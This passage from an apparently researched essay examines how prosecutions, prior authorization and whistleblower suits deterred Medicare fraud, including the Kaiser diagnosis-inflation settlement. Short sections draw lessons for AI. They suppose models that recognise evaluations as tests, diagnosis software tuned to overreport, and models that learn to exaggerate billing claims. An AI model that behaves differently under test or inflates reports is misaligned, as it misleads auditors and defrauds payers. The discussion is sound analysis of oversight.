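The evidence that criminal cases reduced rides is fairly strong, with significance at the 1% level. The fall in payments is significant only at the 10% level, which means that if the cases had no effect on payments, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero up to one time in ten.

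In criminal cases, payments to indicted companies dropped almost to zero, but this accounted for only about 15% of the fall in a district's spending. The rest came from companies that prosecutors had not charged, which presumably saw the indictment and became more careful. So a late penalty produced some general deterrence in a market full of small and dishonest firms.

Civil cases had no detectable effect, even on the companies sued. However, the estimate for payments is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a 23% fall to a 19% rise. The estimate for rides is more precise and is consistent with a fall of about 10% at most.

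Another problem is that the study dates each civil case from the filing of the complaint. A whistleblower's suit may stay under seal for much of the following two years, and it cannot deter other companies while they don't know about it.

Prior authorization worked largely by stopping payments. In the first three states, Medicare refused to pay 5.7% of claims in the year before the rule and 22.7% in January 2015. Among companies that left the business when the rule began, the share of claims refused rose from 8.1% to 52.5%. Refusals then declined, which suggests that the remaining companies stopped submitting claims they expected Medicare to refuse. CMS approval figures fit this explanation. Contractors approved 35% of requests in the first year and between 59% and 66% in each of the next four.

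### Whether patients suffered

Eliason and colleagues found no sign that the prior approval rule, which stopped 60% of rides, kept sick people from reaching dialysis. They found no measurable change in deaths, hospital stays or dialysis sessions, and could rule out a fall of even 0.6% in the number of sessions. Patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the rule also did no worse. Patients who still rode by ambulance after the rule were sicker on average and rode for fewer months, as one would expect if the rule mainly stopped rides for people who didn't need an ambulance.

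*Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022), a separate, federally funded study, found similar savings. It followed about 1.7 million people with kidney failure or severe pressure sores, the two groups that use these rides most. Spending on the rides fell by 77%, and total Medicare spending on these patients fell by 2.4%. But the share of kidney patients who needed emergency dialysis in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of 7.7%.

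Hospital stays for complications of kidney failure fell in the same study, so the emergency sessions did not clearly make patients sicker. Still, some patients probably missed scheduled sessions because they lost their ride. Eliason and his co-authors did not report emergency dialysis separately, and an average over all sessions could easily hide a problem of this size.

Medicare first required prior approval in states where use of dialysis ambulances was exceptionally high. Contreary and colleagues therefore expected a smaller effect in the rest of the country, where there was less improper use to remove.

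### Why fraud paid

To explain the results, Eliason and colleagues used a version of Becker's condition with two kinds of penalty. A company commits fraud if

G > p₁ × F₁ + p₂ × F₂

where G is the profit from fraud, p₁ and F₁ are the chance and size of a criminal penalty, and p₂ and F₂ are the same for a civil one. The civil penalty is triple damages, capped by the company's assets. The criminal penalty adds the owner's dread of prison, which doesn't depend on what the company can pay. That may be why criminal cases worked better.

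The researchers estimated that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. In that period 28 faced criminal cases and 44 faced civil ones, so the chances of facing each were about 2.4% and 3.8%. The researchers used freedom-of-information requests to learn how much the government had collected. In the 27 cases for which they got an answer, it had recovered just under $1.2 million on average, or 51% of what the defendants owed. Ten defendants had paid in full, and eleven had paid less than a fifth.

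Multiplying the combined chance of a lawsuit by the average recovery gives an expected penalty of about $72,000. The companies in these lawsuits had each received about $5.4 million from Medicare. If we ignore the risk of prison, fraud was therefore profitable for any company whose revenue exceeded its costs by more than 1.4%.

Prior authorization instead changed the left side of the condition. Using the denial rates, the researchers estimated that it cut a fraudulent company's revenue by about 70%, or $3.8 million. The added paperwork cost an average company at most $3,500 over its life, too little to matter much. To stay profitable on the remaining revenue, a company would need total costs below about $1.5 million. Its revenue before the rule must therefore have been about 3.5 times its costs, which few ambulance companies could manage.

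The model also implies that prior authorization would deter more than civil suits even if every fraudulent company were sure to be sued. With the averages above, a suit would cost a company about $1.2 million, while prior authorization took away $3.8 million.

This result depends on how little the defendants paid. Triple damages on $5.4 million would be $16.2 million, more than four times what a company lost under prior authorization. But a recovery of $1.2 million at a rate of 51% implies that the average defendant owed only about $2.3 million. Prosecutors may have been able to prove only some of the fraud, or they may have settled for less. If a company owed the full $16.2 million and could pay it, the certainty of a lawsuit would deter it far more than prior authorization.

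But companies had only a 6% chance of being sued, so even one able to pay triple damages in full would have faced an expected penalty of about $1 million. Fraud would still have been profitable if its revenue exceeded its costs by more than about 23%. To deter companies like these, the government needed both a much better chance of detecting fraud and defendants who could pay.

### What each approach cost

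Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running prior authorization nationwide would cost $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. The rule reduced spending in the pilot states by more than $300 million in its first two years. The researchers calculate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion and avoided 21.2 million rides if the rule had applied from 2003.

A lawsuit costs an estimated $250,000 to $300,000. At the lower figure, suing all 1,150 suspected companies would cost about $290 million, as much as running the prior approval rule nationwide for ten years. It would also overwhelm prosecutors, because the typical federal attorney who had ever led a health care fraud case handled only five criminal ones in a career.

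Individual prosecutions look like good value, however. The study estimates that criminal enforcement cut payments by $615,000 per district per month, or almost $15 million over two years. This took an average of 1.6 indictments per district, at a cost of less than $500,000. The estimate is probably rough, given the weak evidence on payments, but even a tenth of it would cover the cost.

Prosecutors added little to this success by bringing further cases in the same district. The comparison therefore supports adding an upfront check in a market like this one, but it gives no reason to stop prosecuting.

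### The threat that was always there

The False Claims Act and the criminal fraud laws applied in every district throughout the study. Eliason and colleagues could therefore measure what happened when someone sued under those laws, but not how many more companies might have cheated without them. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate the effect of a new litigation regime.

They did look for indirect evidence. If companies respond to the general threat of prosecution, fraud should fall where federal attorneys spend more hours in court. They found no such drop, and the data rule out, for example, that a 10% increase in criminal court hours reduced payments by more than about 3%. But the test is weak evidence on whether the law itself deters fraud, because the hours covered every kind of case and the owner of an ambulance company is unlikely to know how busy the local prosecutors are.

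The success of prior authorization may also depend on that law. Prior authorization relies on doctors to sign honest statements, and a doctor who signs a false one risks prosecution. No district tried prior authorization without that threat.

### From ambulances to AI systems

The paperwork check is the hardest part to reproduce for an opaque AI system. Medicare had to answer one question about each ambulance patient, and a doctor outside the company had usually recorded the answer already. One approval could last for weeks, and a company could not temporarily change a patient's condition to pass the review.

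With diagnosis software, an auditor faces a new question for each diagnosis, and the patient's chart may not be independent evidence if the software prompted the doctor to add the diagnosis. Often no outside record exists to check a developer's claim about a model's safety, so the auditor has to rely on evaluations that the model may recognize as tests.

Rejection alone deterred ambulance companies because they still had to pay for vehicles and crews after losing 70% of their revenue. It would do less to deter an insurer whose software can produce another false diagnosis for almost nothing, unless each rejection also carried a fine.

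The low chance of a lawsuit applies only partly to large insurers and leading AI developers. Prosecutors faced more than a thousand small ambulance companies, but there are few enough of these larger firms for a regulator to watch each one. Large firms also have more employees who might report them. But proof may be harder to get. Investigators in one ambulance case had video of supposedly bedridden patients walking, and no evidence that simple would show that a company had tuned a model to overreport.

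Small software vendors also have limited liability and can close before the government collects, as the ambulance companies did. League told Moist that such defendants in effect reply, "Sorry, the company doesn't exist anymore". A national insurer cannot close so easily. Leder-Luis and Malani (2025) review the research in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* and conclude that civil suits are largely ineffective against small firms but can strongly deter large providers such as hospitals. Leder-Luis also co-wrote the ambulance study.

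## Whistleblower suits that changed Medicare billing

The best evidence that False Claims Act suits change billing comes from cases against large hospitals and drug makers. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023; final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025) examined four groups of whistleblower suits over Medicare billing. The defendants paid $1.9 billion to settle, and Leder-Luis estimated that the suits saved Medicare another $18.9 billion over five years by reducing the billing they challenged. But more than 90% of that saving came from one group of suits, and Medicare also changed its payment rules for the billing in that group.

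### Estimating spending without a lawsuit

Measuring what a suit saved requires estimating what Medicare would have spent without it. Leder-Luis did this with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other spending that the suits did not target. The weights make the mix follow the suspect spending as closely as possible before the first suit. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

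Spending driven by fraud often grows unusually fast, so few other kinds of spending grow the same way at the same time. Leder-Luis therefore also used spending that had grown similarly in other years for comparison, shifting its dates to line up with the suspect spending. This assumes that spending on a profitable billing practice grows in much the same way whenever the practice begins.

The estimated saving is the sum, over the 60 months after the first suit, of

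(C − A) / 1.1^(t/12)

where C is the synthetic control's spending in month t, A is the actual spending, and the denominator discounts later savings at 10% a year. If patients moved to a cheaper kind of care, Leder-Luis subtracted the extra spending on that.

Leder-Luis calls the result specific deterrence, but in three of the four groups the spending counts payments to providers that nobody sued, so the estimate also includes some general deterrence. It leaves out any effect on other kinds of fraud.

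| Case | First suit | First settlement | Paid in settlements | Estimated saving | Saving per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier payments | November 2002 | December 2004 | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Botox | June 2007 | August 2010 | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Kyphoplasty | December 2005 | May 2008 | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Hospital admissions | Late 2004 | December 2007 | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
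| Total | | | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.91 |

The savings are counted over the five years after the first whistleblower files, so much of the total came before anyone had paid a penalty. If the suits caused the change, an investigation can alter billing well before it ends. The delay before penalties would then do less harm than simply discounting them suggests, at least for stopping misconduct already under way.

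### Botox, spine surgery and hospital admissions

Whistleblowers alleged that Allergan, the maker of Botox, illegally promoted it for headaches, a use that US drug regulators had not approved and Medicare did not cover. Allergan allegedly told doctors to record diagnoses that Medicare did cover. The company paid $600 million, including a $375 million criminal fine. About two months later, regulators approved Botox for migraine. Billing under the suspect codes ended up slightly higher than in the synthetic control, an estimate of billing without the suit, so the suit did not measurably reduce it.

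Kyphoplasty repairs a fractured vertebra by injecting bone cement through the skin. Patients can safely go home the same day. Medicare paid hospitals $500 to $2,000 for an outpatient procedure and $6,000 to $11,000 if the patient was admitted. The whistleblowers alleged that Kyphon, which sold surgical kits for the procedure, encouraged hospitals to admit patients so that it could charge more for the kits. Kyphon paid $75 million, and about 140 hospitals settled later. Spending on short hospital stays fell by $539 million compared with the synthetic control, while outpatient spending rose by $258 million.

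That result could easily be due to chance. Leder-Luis repeated the calculation for each of 30 comparison groups as if it had been the target of a suit, and the real fall was larger than those calculated for 26 of them. There was no sign that the change harmed patients.

Allergan and Kyphon paid because they had allegedly led doctors and hospitals to submit false claims for these treatments, though neither company billed Medicare for them itself. A software vendor might also lead doctors and hospitals to submit false claims.

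In the fourth group, hospitals allegedly admitted emergency patients whom they should have kept under observation or treated as outpatients, at a much lower price. Seven settlements covered 135 hospitals, 119 of which belonged to one chain, Community Health Systems. Leder-Luis compared the defendants with randomly assembled groups of hospitals in states without such suits. Inpatient spending fell by $1.1 billion, and outpatient spending also fell slightly, though one would expect it to rise.

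### The outlier payments case

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each type of hospital stay. If a patient is exceptionally expensive to treat, it adds an *outlier payment*, which covers 80% of the cost above a deductible. Medicare could not observe the cost directly, so it estimated it by multiplying the hospital's list price for the stay by the hospital's ratio of costs to list prices. That ratio came from accounts three or four years old.

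Suppose the fixed price is $10,000 and the deductible is $20,000, so outlier payments begin at a cost of $30,000. A stay costs the hospital $30,000 and has a list price of $60,000, and the hospital's ratio of costs to list prices is one half. Medicare estimates the cost correctly and pays nothing extra. If the hospital then doubles all its list prices, Medicare still multiplies the new $120,000 price by one half, estimates the cost at $60,000, and pays an extra $24,000 for the same stay.

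A hospital chain could inflate the apparent cost of every patient with a single decision at headquarters to raise prices, which comes close to optimized misreporting by software. *Appendix To: Turbocharging Profits?* (2025), by the economists Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, quotes an SEC complaint alleging that managers at Tenet Healthcare worked out in 1999 exactly how far to raise prices to meet the company's earnings targets. A commenter had warned Medicare about this weakness in 1988, and officials replied that hospitals had little to gain from exploiting it.

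A whistleblower sued Tenet on November 4, 2002. In 2006, Tenet paid $788 million over outlier payments, without admitting guilt. Hospitals said that Medicare's formula was at fault and that they had broken no law.

### How much of the $17.5 billion to believe

Medicare closed the loophole while the suits were still in progress. CMS (2003) announced a final rule in June 2003 that required newer cost data and let Medicare's contractors recalculate suspicious payments later, with the changes taking effect that August and October. *Turbocharging Profits?* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024), the paper the appendix belongs to, shows a sudden drop in outlier payments in 2004. More than four of the five years in Leder-Luis's estimate fall after the rule, and his main text doesn't separate the rule's effect from the suits'.

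The whistleblowers may deserve some credit for the rule, since Gupta and his co-authors write that whistleblowers helped press the government to close the loophole. But Medicare would probably have changed the formula before long even if nobody had sued, because Tenet's reliance on outlier payments was already drawing so much attention. A financial analyst published a report on it in October 2002, and by late November an analyst at the bank UBS Warburg expected Medicare to act soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenet's Medicare Loophole to Close Soon, Analyst Says*.

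The size of the estimate is also hard to accept. In the synthetic control, outlier payments keep rising at about their earlier pace for five more years. CMS put the overpayments at a little over $2 billion in 2002. Five years at $2 billion a year would be worth about $8 billion at Leder-Luis's discount rate, less than half his figure. Gupta and colleagues conservatively estimate that hospitals gained about $3 billion from the practice from 1998 to 2003. Medicare was also unlikely to let outlier payments grow unchecked, because it aimed to keep them near 5.1% of its hospital payments and had roughly tripled the deductible between 1998 and 2002 to hold them down.

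Leder-Luis also estimated the savings under simpler assumptions. The total is $13.7 billion if spending in all four cases would otherwise have continued along its earlier straight-line trend, and $5.6 billion if it would have stayed flat. Both estimates use a less generous forecast than the synthetic control, but they still include any savings caused by the 2003 rule rather than the suits.

The statistical test provides only weak evidence. The outlier estimate exceeded those for all five comparison groups, but if the six estimates differed only by chance, it would be the largest one time in six.

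There is some evidence that hospitals curbed their billing before the rule. In June 2003, CMS said it was still overpaying about $3 million a day, or $1.1 billion a year, roughly half the 2002 figure. Bad publicity, the higher deductible and fear of lawsuits may each explain part of this fall.

Excluding the outlier, the other three cases saved an estimated total of about $1.5 billion and settled for $987 million, or $1.48 saved for each dollar paid. This is much less than the figure with the outlier included, but the savings are in addition to the money recovered.

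### A second study of hospital admissions

In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) returned to the admissions suits with a stronger design. They used data on 238 million emergency visits from 2005 to 2019, as Leder-Luis explained in a talk at the health department, *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (2026). They compared eight hospital systems that settled, which included 205 hospitals, with systems that had followed similar trends but faced no enforcement. Because the suits came at different times and both groups faced the same national rules, a change in Medicare policy is much less likely to distort the result.

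Admission rates at the investigated hospitals fell by 3.6 percentage points, or about 10%. Medicare's spending on a patient in the 90 days after a visit fell by $380, or 3.9%. Deaths within 30 days did not rise, and the estimate is a small fall. Return visits to the emergency department rose by 3.4%, which Leder-Luis attributes to patients being at home and able to return, instead of in a hospital bed.

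The estimated saving is $1.3 billion over five years. The Justice Department recovered $476 million from these hospitals, so each dollar recovered came with about $2.70 in savings. The earlier study estimated $7.09 per dollar for a smaller group of admissions cases. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much a successful suit against a large hospital chain can save. It may still overstate the savings, because prosecutors chose whom to pursue and hospitals with unusually high admission rates might have fallen back toward normal without a suit. The comparison with similar hospitals reduces that risk.

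Leder-Luis cites findings by Howard and Desai that False Claims Act investigations reduced angioplasties, which open blocked arteries, at the hospitals investigated. Howard and McCarthy also found that enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices.

### Costs and the choice of cases

The four groups are far from a random sample. Leder-Luis started with 325 Justice Department press releases, sorted the usable ones into 54 groups by type of misconduct, and kept four with settlements above $100 million that he could trace in Medicare's data. The department issues such releases mostly to announce successes, but only 36% of the 3,269 closed whistleblower health care suits in his data recovered any money. The four groups account for about 7% of all the money from health care suits.

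Multiplying the total recovered under the Act by ten, or even by three, would therefore greatly overstate its benefits. The estimates also don't measure what the law as a whole achieves. *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the study as quantifying the value of the False Claims Act, but Leder-Luis notes that he measured the benefit of particular cases while taking the Act's existence as given.

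The public cost is low, though, even counting the suits that fail. Leder-Luis estimated that the government spent at most $108.5 million on health care whistleblower suits in 2018. Nearly all of that was the Justice Department's spending on health care fraud, including work unrelated to whistleblowers. There were 445 new cases that year, so the government spent less than $250,000 per case. The $1.5 billion saved in the three smaller groups would pay for more than a dozen years of spending at the 2018 level, without counting any settlement money.

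### Why these suits worked

Leder-Luis, who is on leave from Boston University to work for the White House's anti-fraud task force, attributes the contrast with the ambulance companies to the defendants' size, since a hospital will not close over a $10 million settlement.

Large firms also risk exclusion from Medicare if they break the settlement's terms, which could ruin a hospital. Many defendants also sign *corporate integrity agreements*, which put them under the supervision of the health department's inspector general. Some of the improvement may therefore come from continued monitoring, which makes these cases weaker evidence that fines alone deter misreporting.

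The misconduct was easy to see in billing data once someone knew where to look. Hospitals' list prices rose sharply, or patients stayed overnight for a procedure that didn't require it. Insiders supplied evidence of why this had happened, which the data could not show. In the case against Beth Israel, a New York hospital, an executive had written of "feeling a bit giddy" about the prospect of $10 million in outlier payments, according to Gupta and colleagues. A colleague worried that someone would detect the scheme.

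The contrast with the ambulance suits may arise partly because the ambulance study included every suit its authors could find, while Leder-Luis picked the largest successes.

None of this shows that the Act deterred hospitals from inflating their prices. It was in force throughout, with triple damages, yet Gupta and colleagues identified 180 hospitals that probably gamed outlier payments. They suggest that fear of the Act may have held others back, but they do not measure this. They estimate roughly that Tenet's shareholders and executives received $1 billion from the practice, which is more than Tenet later paid to settle the outlier claims. A manager who could foresee this in 1999 would have had little financial reason to avoid the practice.

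### What large recoveries show

The four cases suggest that recoveries are a poor measure of deterrence or of whether the law works, though critics can read multibillion-dollar totals as a sign of weak deterrence and supporters treat them as proof that the law works. The Botox suit recovered more than three times as much as the admissions suits but saved nothing, while the admissions suits saved over $1 billion.

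The size of a settlement may not reflect how much a suit saves, because the settlement depends on past losses and the saving depends on what the firm would have done next. A small fraud that could continue for decades is worth stopping, but suing over it yields little money, so whistleblowers have little reason to pursue it.

Recovery totals also depend heavily on a few very large cases. Whistleblowers have won about 75 health care suits a year since 1995, according to Leder-Luis. In that time the annual total rose from $81 million to more than $4 billion in 2012, when a single settlement by the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline brought in $1.5 billion. The number of successful suits hardly changed, so the growth in dollars is weak evidence that firms became more likely to get caught.

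Most fraud probably goes unpunished, as the critics say. Leder-Luis and Malani compare recoveries of a little over $5 billion a year with more than $100 billion in improper federal health payments in 2023. The gap does not measure fraud, because many improper payments result from honest mistakes or missing paperwork. Still, Leder-Luis and Malani conclude that the government likely recovers only a small part of what it loses.

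### Could an insider expose a misreporting AI system?

An engineer at a company that sells diagnosis software may be better able to document misreporting than a hospital employee was in 2002. The engineer might see the reward used in training, a change to the confidence threshold, and accuracy test results. If managers lowered the threshold to meet a revenue target and wrote down the reason, the evidence would resemble Tenet's price calculation.

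A whistleblower's case is harder to prove if nobody asked for false reports. If a company trains a model on records of which claims insurers paid, and the model learns to exaggerate claims, an engineer could show the exaggeration but might have no document showing that anyone knew about it. The developer may also hold the training records while the hospitals hold the patients' charts, so one insider is unlikely to have both.

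Outsiders can also look for fraud by mining billing data, and anyone who finds a suspicious pattern can file a suit. Gupta and colleagues used an algorithm to flag hospitals whose list prices and outlier payments had both risen unusually fast. Excluding Tenet, they identified 33 hospitals that the Justice Department had accused. The algorithm flagged 26 of them, classed six as borderline and cleared one. It also flagged many hospitals that nobody had sued. Leder-Luis suggests that Medicare could do some of this work itself with machine learning and automated audits.

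But a pattern in the data doesn't prove that anyone knew the claims were false, and an outsider who has only that pattern will struggle to show that someone did. For statements about an AI model's safety, there may be no public data to analyze.

Money limits what whistleblowers will pursue. In Leder-Luis's model, a whistleblower and lawyer sue if

π × s × R > C

where π is the chance of winning, s is their share, R is the amount recovered and C is what the suit costs them, including damage to the whistleblower's career. Take a 36% chance and a 20% share, and suppose the suit costs them $1 million. They need to expect a recovery of about $14 million, while the median successful health care suit brought in $1.5 million. A well-paid AI engineer has a great deal of future income at stake, so only a very large fraud would be worth reporting for the reward.

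Private suits could also disappear or become rarer if the constitutional challenge pending in the Zafirov case, or another like it, succeeds. The government had joined about four-fifths of the successful health care suits in Leder-Luis's data, so most of them might survive a ruling that only barred whistleblowers from proceeding without the government. A ban on all private suits would do more damage, because the government often relies on whistleblowers to choose its targets. Gupta and colleagues note that in the outlier cases, the government mainly sued hospitals where a whistleblower had come forward.

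## Kaiser Permanente: twelve years from whistleblower complaint to settlement

Between 2013 and 2020, whistleblowers filed six suits accusing Kaiser Permanente of inflating its members' diagnoses to collect more from Medicare. Kaiser combines insurance plans, hospitals and large groups of doctors. In January 2026, five of its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million, which the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims described as the largest False Claims Act settlement to date over risk adjustment. The case is a close precedent for AI billing tools, because algorithms picked out many of the diagnoses and doctors then came under pressure to agree.

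Kaiser admitted nothing, and no court found it liable. Most of the known detail comes from the Department of Justice's *United States’ Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), in which prosecutors chose the evidence that most helped their case. According to the Associated Press' *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud* (2026), Kaiser called the case a dispute over how to interpret Medicare's documentation requirements and said it settled to avoid the delay and cost of a trial.

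### How a diagnosis becomes money

In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays roughly this amount for each member:

base payment × (demographic score + weights of the recorded conditions)

A score of 1.0 represents a member with average expected costs. In an example from the Department of Justice, a patient's age, sex and similar facts give a score of 0.60. One serious condition adds 0.30 and another adds 0.20, for a total of 1.10. If the base payment is $10,000, the two diagnoses raise the payment to the insurer from $6,000 to $11,000.

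Medicare sorts related diagnoses into categories and pays only once for each category, so a second code in the same category earns the insurer nothing extra. Diagnoses from one year determine the payments for the next, so doctors have to record even a permanent condition every year, or the insurer stops getting paid for it.

A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a face-to-face visit. For an outpatient visit, the patient must have had the condition at the time, and it must have required or affected the care given. A claim can therefore be false even if the patient has the condition. Suspected diseases don't count, and a cured cancer counts only as medical history, which almost never pays.

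Kaiser estimated in its training material that raising the average score by 0.01 across all its regions would bring in more than $62 million, and by 2015 the estimate exceeded $80 million. Medicare members were about a tenth of its membership but accounted for more than 30% of its revenue.

### The alleged system

Kaiser allegedly began by searching its records for diagnoses it had not submitted. Algorithms looked for keywords, lab results and prescriptions that suggested a disease no doctor had diagnosed. The Southern California region developed a version that searched doctors' free-text notes, and Kaiser later used it in every region. A program called "refresh" listed diagnoses from roughly the past three years that nobody had recorded again in the current year. In Colorado, Kaiser also paid doctors to search charts for new diagnoses.

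These searches covered only conditions that raised payments. When two auditors discussed searching for a condition linked to a deadly cancer, a manager replied that the strategy was to look only for conditions in the government's payment models. Kaiser also didn't run the data-mining algorithms on its traditional Medicare patients, for whom it couldn't earn these extra payments. If the main aim had been better care, the searches would probably have included that condition and those patients.

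Staff then sent doctors messages called queries. Under industry standards, a query should not push the doctor toward a particular diagnosis or mention money, but many of Kaiser's allegedly did one or both. In November 2012, for example, a doctor received a query about adding cachexia, a wasting syndrome, to the record of a visit two months earlier. When she didn't respond, a senior doctor wrote to her that Kaiser received "significant additional resources" for coding it. She added the diagnosis two days later.

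Doctors who agreed to a query wrote an addendum, a note added to the record of a past visit. They could type a short code that inserted ready-made text saying that they recalled the visit. From 2009 to 2018, they added over 150,000 diagnoses more than 90 days after the visit, including over 6,000 that came more than a year later. Some employees called the year-end rush to add diagnoses the "dash for cash". In January, 13% of the added diagnoses concerned visits more than 90 days old, compared with over half in December. Part of that difference is expected, because by December there are many more old visits from the same year to amend.

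In Northern California, doctors who declined to add the diagnosis had to give written reasons for other staff to review, while those who added it generally heard no more about it. One manager worried that doctors would be less likely to add diagnoses without these reviews.

From 2012, Kaiser's Northern California region based 40% of each facility's performance money on how well it captured four target conditions and 60% on how well it refreshed old diagnoses. The region aimed to refresh 99% of those diagnoses and reached 99.2% that year. In Colorado, the medical group calculated that spending $350,000 on chart reviewers and payments to doctors had brought Kaiser $24 million in five months.

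The campaign to record aortic atherosclerosis, a hardening of the body's largest artery, combined all these methods. Kaiser's Northern California region told radiologists to note even minor calcium in the aorta. Software searched their reports for the relevant words, and doctors received queries asking them to add the diagnosis, which was worth about $2,500 to $3,000 per patient. Doctors objected that each new diagnosis would automatically enroll the patient in a program to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which meant more follow-up work. Managers responded by ending the automatic enrollment.

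Doctors in Northern California added this diagnosis to past visits 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012. By 2018, over 40% of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients in California had the diagnosis, up from about 2% before the campaign. The government estimated that the increase brought Kaiser more than $500 million in that state alone.

### Complete coding and false coding

Many of the patients with this diagnosis probably did have hardened arteries. One Kaiser doctor called the condition "nearly ubiquitous in patients this age" but clinically unimportant in almost all cases. If nobody considered it at the visit, the diagnosis was true but ineligible for payment. Kaiser's description of the case as a dispute over documentation fits these diagnoses best.

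It fits other examples badly. A Colorado doctor, after a query, added a breathing disorder that occurs only in obese people to the record of a woman who was five feet nine inches tall and weighed 108 pounds. An obese patient who came in with knee pain was diagnosed with malnutrition, even though the patient's regular doctor had recorded that there was none.

In an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the judge dismissed part of the government's case and let the rest continue. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the surviving claims covered both medically wrong diagnoses and accurate ones that broke Medicare's rules. The case settled before a trial could determine how many there were of each.

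More diagnoses can also mean better records, because doctors sometimes treat a condition and forget to write it down. Medicare allows an addendum to correct that. Kaiser's average risk score rose from about 0.90 in 2004 to 1.16 in 2014, which raised its Medicare revenue per patient by roughly 30%. Some of this increase may reflect more complete coding, since Kaiser's insurance plans and doctors shared one records system and could find omissions more easily than most insurers.

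Searching only for missing diagnoses makes records more complete but not more accurate, because it leaves the wrong diagnoses in place. Some errors would have been easy to prevent. Software can compare an obesity diagnosis with the patient's weight, although a test of whether a condition mattered at a visit is much harder to program. Prosecutors alleged that managers knew the aortic program was flagging patients who did not have the disease, and left it unchanged because they feared losing money.

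### Where the twelve years went

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009–2018 | Conduct covered by the settlement |
| August 2013 | First whistleblower suit, filed under seal |
| July 2021 | The government joins part of the case |
| October 2021 | The government files its own complaint |
| October 2025 | The case pauses for settlement talks |
| January 2026 | Settlement for $556 million |
| March 2026 | Dismissal of the government's case |

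The first whistleblower, Osinek, was a medical coder who trained staff and managed audits at a Kaiser facility near San Francisco. Osinek's complaint was still sealed almost eight years after its filing, when the United States (2021) gave notice that it would join the case and asked the court to unseal the complaint. Nearly two-thirds of the twelve years between complaint and settlement had therefore passed before the government publicly committed to the case.

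Litigation took most of the remaining time. According to a *Motion to Stay Discovery* (2026) in a related suit, the two sides paused the main case in October 2025 to negotiate. The *Order on Joint Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026) ended that case five months later. An earlier government decision could have saved more time than faster courts would have.

Whistleblowers also had to wait, and only some were paid. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* put their share at $95 million, or 17% of the settlement, for claims brought by Osinek and James Taylor, a Colorado doctor. Taylor had co-chaired Kaiser's data-mining group, so working on a system doesn't necessarily rule out a reward for exposing it.

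Jeffrey Mazik, another former employee, had accused Kaiser of tampering with its fraud detection software. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Kaiser Employee Denied Share of $556 Million Fraud Settlement* (2026), a judge denied him the $44 million he sought because his allegations were materially different from those in the settled suits. He has appealed. An engineer who reports one part of a system runs a similar risk if the settlement covers a different part.

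### Whether the practice paid

Prosecutors alleged that Kaiser received about $1 billion for nearly 500,000 diagnoses added through addenda. The settlement is 56% of that sum, without adjusting for the delay. The Department of Justice classed $278 million of the settlement as restitution, so Kaiser paid exactly twice the restitution amount, although the law allows three times.

Medicare pays for a diagnosis in the following year, so these payments arrived from about 2010 to 2019. If they were spread evenly, the average dollar came at the start of 2015, eleven years before the settlement. The agreement charged 4.25% interest a year, but only from October 15, 2025. Applying that rate to the full eleven years, the value of the settlement in early 2015 was

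$556 million / 1.0425^11 = $352 million

At a return of 10% a year, it was only $195 million.

Whether Kaiser came out ahead also depends on how much of the $1 billion it wasn't owed, and no court decided that amount. The table compares three possible amounts with the discounted settlement. The lowest uses the restitution figure, and the middle one applies the 60% error rate from a 2016 internal audit by Kaiser.

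| Money Kaiser was not owed | Net result at 4.25% | Net result at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (every added diagnosis invalid) | Gain of $648 million | Gain of $805 million |
| $600 million (60% invalid) | Gain of $248 million | Gain of $405 million |
| $278 million (restitution figure) | Loss of $74 million | Gain of $83 million |

Kaiser loses money only if the restitution figure is right and it earned a low return on the money. The parties negotiated that figure, so it may be well below the true loss. But the calculation leaves out Kaiser's legal costs, any harm to its reputation and the money it returned for some Colorado diagnoses, all of which reduce the gain.

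Triple damages might not have reversed the result. *US joins Medicare fraud lawsuit against Kaiser* (Daily Journal, 2021) put Kaiser's potential exposure at $3 billion. At a 10% discount rate, $3 billion paid in January 2026 would be worth $1.05 billion in early 2015, barely more than the alleged gain. Penalties for each claim could have changed this. Even at the old minimum of $5,500 per claim, half a million false claims would add $2.75 billion, if a court were willing to impose it.

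Based on these figures, the penalty Kaiser paid, at this delay, probably failed to take away the profit. The figures do not measure what Kaiser's managers expected in 2009. The managers could not have known that anyone would sue, which made the threat weaker than the calculation implies, but they may also have feared a much larger penalty.

The settlement also seems to have brought less supervision than many hospital settlements did. Bass, Berry & Sims noted that the government had not announced a corporate integrity agreement. Monitoring under such agreements may explain some of the improvement at hospitals after they settled.

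### Whether the suits changed the practice

The alleged conduct continued for about five years after the first suit. In Northern California, doctors added a diagnosis of aortic atherosclerosis to records of past visits about 11,500 times in each of 2013 and 2014, with no sign of an early decline. But the suit was under seal, and it is unclear when Kaiser learned of it or of an investigation. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a company reacts to a suit it knows about.

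The Kaiser case is better evidence on the general threat of a lawsuit. In 2011, before any of the six suits, a Northern California manager reminded colleagues that they had avoided publicizing the dollar value of diagnoses, "particularly in any printed / discoverable format", meaning one that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. The email appears to show that the prospect of a suit was already influencing what managers wrote down, while the searches and queries continued.

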